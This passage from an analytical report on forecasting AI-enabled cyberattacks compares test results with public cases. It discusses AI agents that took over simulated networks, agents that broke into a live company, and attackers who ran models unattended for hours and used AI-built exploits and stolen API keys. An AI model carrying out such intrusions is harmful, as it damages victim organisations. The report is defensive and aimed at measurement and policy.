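Models also acted more autonomously in tests than in the reported cases. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April, could take over an entire simulated network without help. In the criminal campaigns that became public over the following months, people still set the objectives and often specified each new task. Part of the reason is that the attackers Anthropic caught were using weaker models, since it found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models. The attackers also had to deal with defenders and make money, neither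 of which a simulation requires.

In one respect, a real incident went further than the tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a live company with its own detection system, and had to find their own way in. They had far more computing power than any simulated test allowed and were in effect a swarm, whereas the institute tested a model making separate attempts. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat results from the simulated networks as an upper limit on what AI agents can do.

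Tests of restricted models can give early warning of what ordinary attackers will do. How much warning they give depends on how soon attackers get a comparable model.

### Why a trend line through the cases misleads

A chart of reported cases can't replace the tests, because reports can rise just from investigators getting better at recognising attacks. Suppose 100 dental chains suffer unattended break-ins every quarter for a year. Investigators recognise 2 percent of them in the first quarter, then 4, 8 and 16 percent as they learn what to look for. The chart would show 2, 4, 8 and 16 cases, so the threat would appear to double every three months even though the number of attacks stayed the same.

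Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins involving their own models. A chart arranged by publication date would show a sudden increase, but much of it would reflect more searching and disclosure. Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old records, and one of those cases dated from January.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found. A company that publishes its most novel cases will seem to show progress in every report, even if the typical attacker is doing the same thing as last year. Anthropic also reported five groups' activities at once, after disrupting them over about nine months, so a chart by publication date would bunch them together.

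Alarming findings can help sell security products. On the day Google reported exploit_agent, it also published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), whose summary presents the shift to autonomous attacks alongside Google's AI defence product. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the claim closely, but Google had the same interest in September, when it reported that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks. AI companies also have a commercial reason not to report cases, since doing so means admitting that somebody misused their models.

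Failed attacks and quiet ones rarely appear among the reported cases. If attackers make their agents quieter or move to open-weight models, the number of reported cases could fall while the number of attacks rises.

For these reasons, the cases are much better evidence of what has happened than of how often it happens. One well-documented break-in without a human approval step proves that attackers can work that way, but if twenty were reported the following year, the practice wouldn't necessarily have become twenty times as common.

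### How fast the methods spread

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and disrupted the five later groups between December 2025 and August 2026. Methods that had seemed remarkable in a state espionage campaign therefore appeared in other groups' operations within three to eleven months. The actual delay must be shorter, because each group had started before Anthropic stopped it. By August 2026, Anthropic had found these methods in use by every class of actor it investigated, including extortionists and a lone activist.

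None of these attackers needed to learn from GTG-1002. The extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report was already using Claude at every stage of an attack before Anthropic caught that group of spies. It seems more likely that one product became good enough and many people noticed independently than that the method spread from one attacker to another. If so, forecasters should expect a new ability to reach everyone who can buy or steal access to the model at about the same time, rather than pass slowly from spies to criminals.

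When a model is behind strict safeguards, most attackers have to wait for a comparable one that they can run themselves. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that wait at six to seven months. If the gap held, open-weight models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in October or November 2026. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of six and a half months means that the leading models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as open-weight models can.

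For most criminals the practical delay is probably longer, since running a strong model takes hardware that people like the BOSSAI operator don't have. Morris reports that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. This also suggests a longer delay, since attackers would have less reason to pay more for stolen access to commercial models if free ones were nearly as useful. Prices may also have risen because supply shrank, perhaps because companies got better at shutting down stolen accounts.

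Ready-made frameworks shorten the delay further, because the attacker doesn't have to build anything. Riley describes one attacker who adapted PentAGI, an open-source penetration-testing platform, and used it from late August to early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for flaws. The case shows how quickly attackers adopt these tools, but scanning is the easiest stage to hand over to AI, so it doesn't show whether the tools can carry out the later stages of an intrusion.

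### The count of exploited zero-days

The number of exploited zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. This seems to be the kind of hard data that forecasters lack.

A month with 22 exploited zero-days seems to be outside the normal range. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, or 6.5 to 8.3 a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If zero-days arrived independently at 11 a month, the figure usually given for 2026, a month with 22 or more would occur by chance only about once in 440 months.

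But the flaws don't arrive independently. In late August, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut's print management software, so a single campaign could account for two of the 22. One busy group, or one investigation that uncovers a set of attack tools, can change a month's total a lot.

August also has a large effect on the year's average. Otto gives 11 a month as the rate earlier in 2026, but *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) seems to give it as the average for the year so far. If that average includes August, the other seven months averaged only about 9.4 and August alone accounts for more than half of the year's increase, and one month is not enough to establish a trend.

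The count also depends on what investigators discover. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in its review of 2025 that its numbers may change as past incidents come to light. The number of newly disclosed flaws of all kinds rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. When researchers report more flaws, software makers have more occasions to check whether someone was already exploiting them. Some of the extra zero-days may therefore reflect attacks that would have gone unnoticed in 2025.

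Most importantly for autonomy, the count doesn't show who or what found each flaw, or whether a person ran the attack. Google calls the confirmed exploitation of AI-discovered flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

#### Flaws that already have patches

The n-day figures relate more closely to what attackers are known to do with AI. Mascellino reports that attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026, counting zero-days and n-days together. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026. N-days almost tripled, accounting for roughly 60 percent of the total increase. In The Record, Greig (2026) quotes Google as attributing the rise to rapid work on high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

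Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have a model study a patch than to search for an unknown flaw. There is some direct evidence that this works. After the PaperCut flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Riley reports that a campaign began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations, and that the security company GreyNoise believes it used AI-built exploits. At one organisation, the intruder gained control of the network's central administration within minutes.

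Another flaw, in remote-access software from BeyondTrust, shows why speed alone doesn't prove that attackers used AI. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within a week. An AI research agent had found the flaw, but neither Mascellino nor Greig reports that the attackers used AI. The time from disclosure to attack is still worth tracking, because a defender has to patch within that time whether the attacker is a person or an agent.

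### What would improve the forecasts

Companies could make their case reports far more useful by publishing a few figures in the same form every time, without releasing an attacker's instructions or tools. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could also collect the figures confidentially and publish totals, which could include cases that companies consider too sensitive or too uninteresting to describe.

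#### Time run unattended

An AI company's logs contain the time of every human instruction and every action by the model. The company could use these times to calculate the longest period the agents worked on each victim's systems without a new instruction, and the median across victims. Anthropic gave similar figures for GTG-1002, with examples in which Claude worked for one to four hours on a sequence that required only minutes of a person's time, but it didn't say how many runs these examples covered.

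The company should also estimate how long the same work would have taken an expert, because the institute measures its time horizons that way. Unit 42 did this for its ransom case, estimating that an intrusion of less than ten hours matched about two weeks of human work. With a dozen such estimates, forecasters could check whether attackers' agents are keeping up with the test results.

#### Success per target

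The few available success rates vary widely. GTG-50029 got into 14 of 42 targets, GTG-1002 into a handful of about 30, and Anthropic describes only three successes among GTG-10007's roughly 50. Because the groups attacked very different organisations, companies should report attempts and successes by type of target and by stage. They also need a common rule for what counts as an attempt. If one company counts every organisation an agent scanned and another counts only those it tried to log in to, their success rates could differ tenfold for identical attacks.

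#### Decisions people kept

For each victim, the company could list the decisions a person made and what the person had seen when making them. This would show whether attackers are giving up control, and it would also help predict how many victims each attacker can handle. An operator who makes five decisions per victim, each taking ten minutes, can handle nine victims in an eight-hour day, while one who makes a single ten-minute decision per victim can handle 48. If the number of decisions per victim fell from one year to the next in comparable campaigns, that would be a strong reason to expect more victims per attacker, even if the models hadn't improved.

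#### Cost per breach

The cost should include computing, servers and the operator's time, for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose each attempt on a clinic costs the dental thief $20 and the files are worth $400. The thief breaks even if one attempt in 20 succeeds. If the cost per attempt falls to $4, one success in 100 is enough, and clinics that were too well protected to be worth attacking become profitable. A forecaster who knew the cost, the success rate and the value of the data could estimate which organisations attackers will turn to next without settling what "fully autonomous" means.

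Stolen API keys make an attack's profitability harder to calculate because someone else pays for the computing. Companies should record both what the model use would have cost at normal prices and what the attacker seems to have paid. If most of the profit comes from stolen access, replacing keys more often could make these attacks unprofitable sooner than improving passwords at each clinic would.
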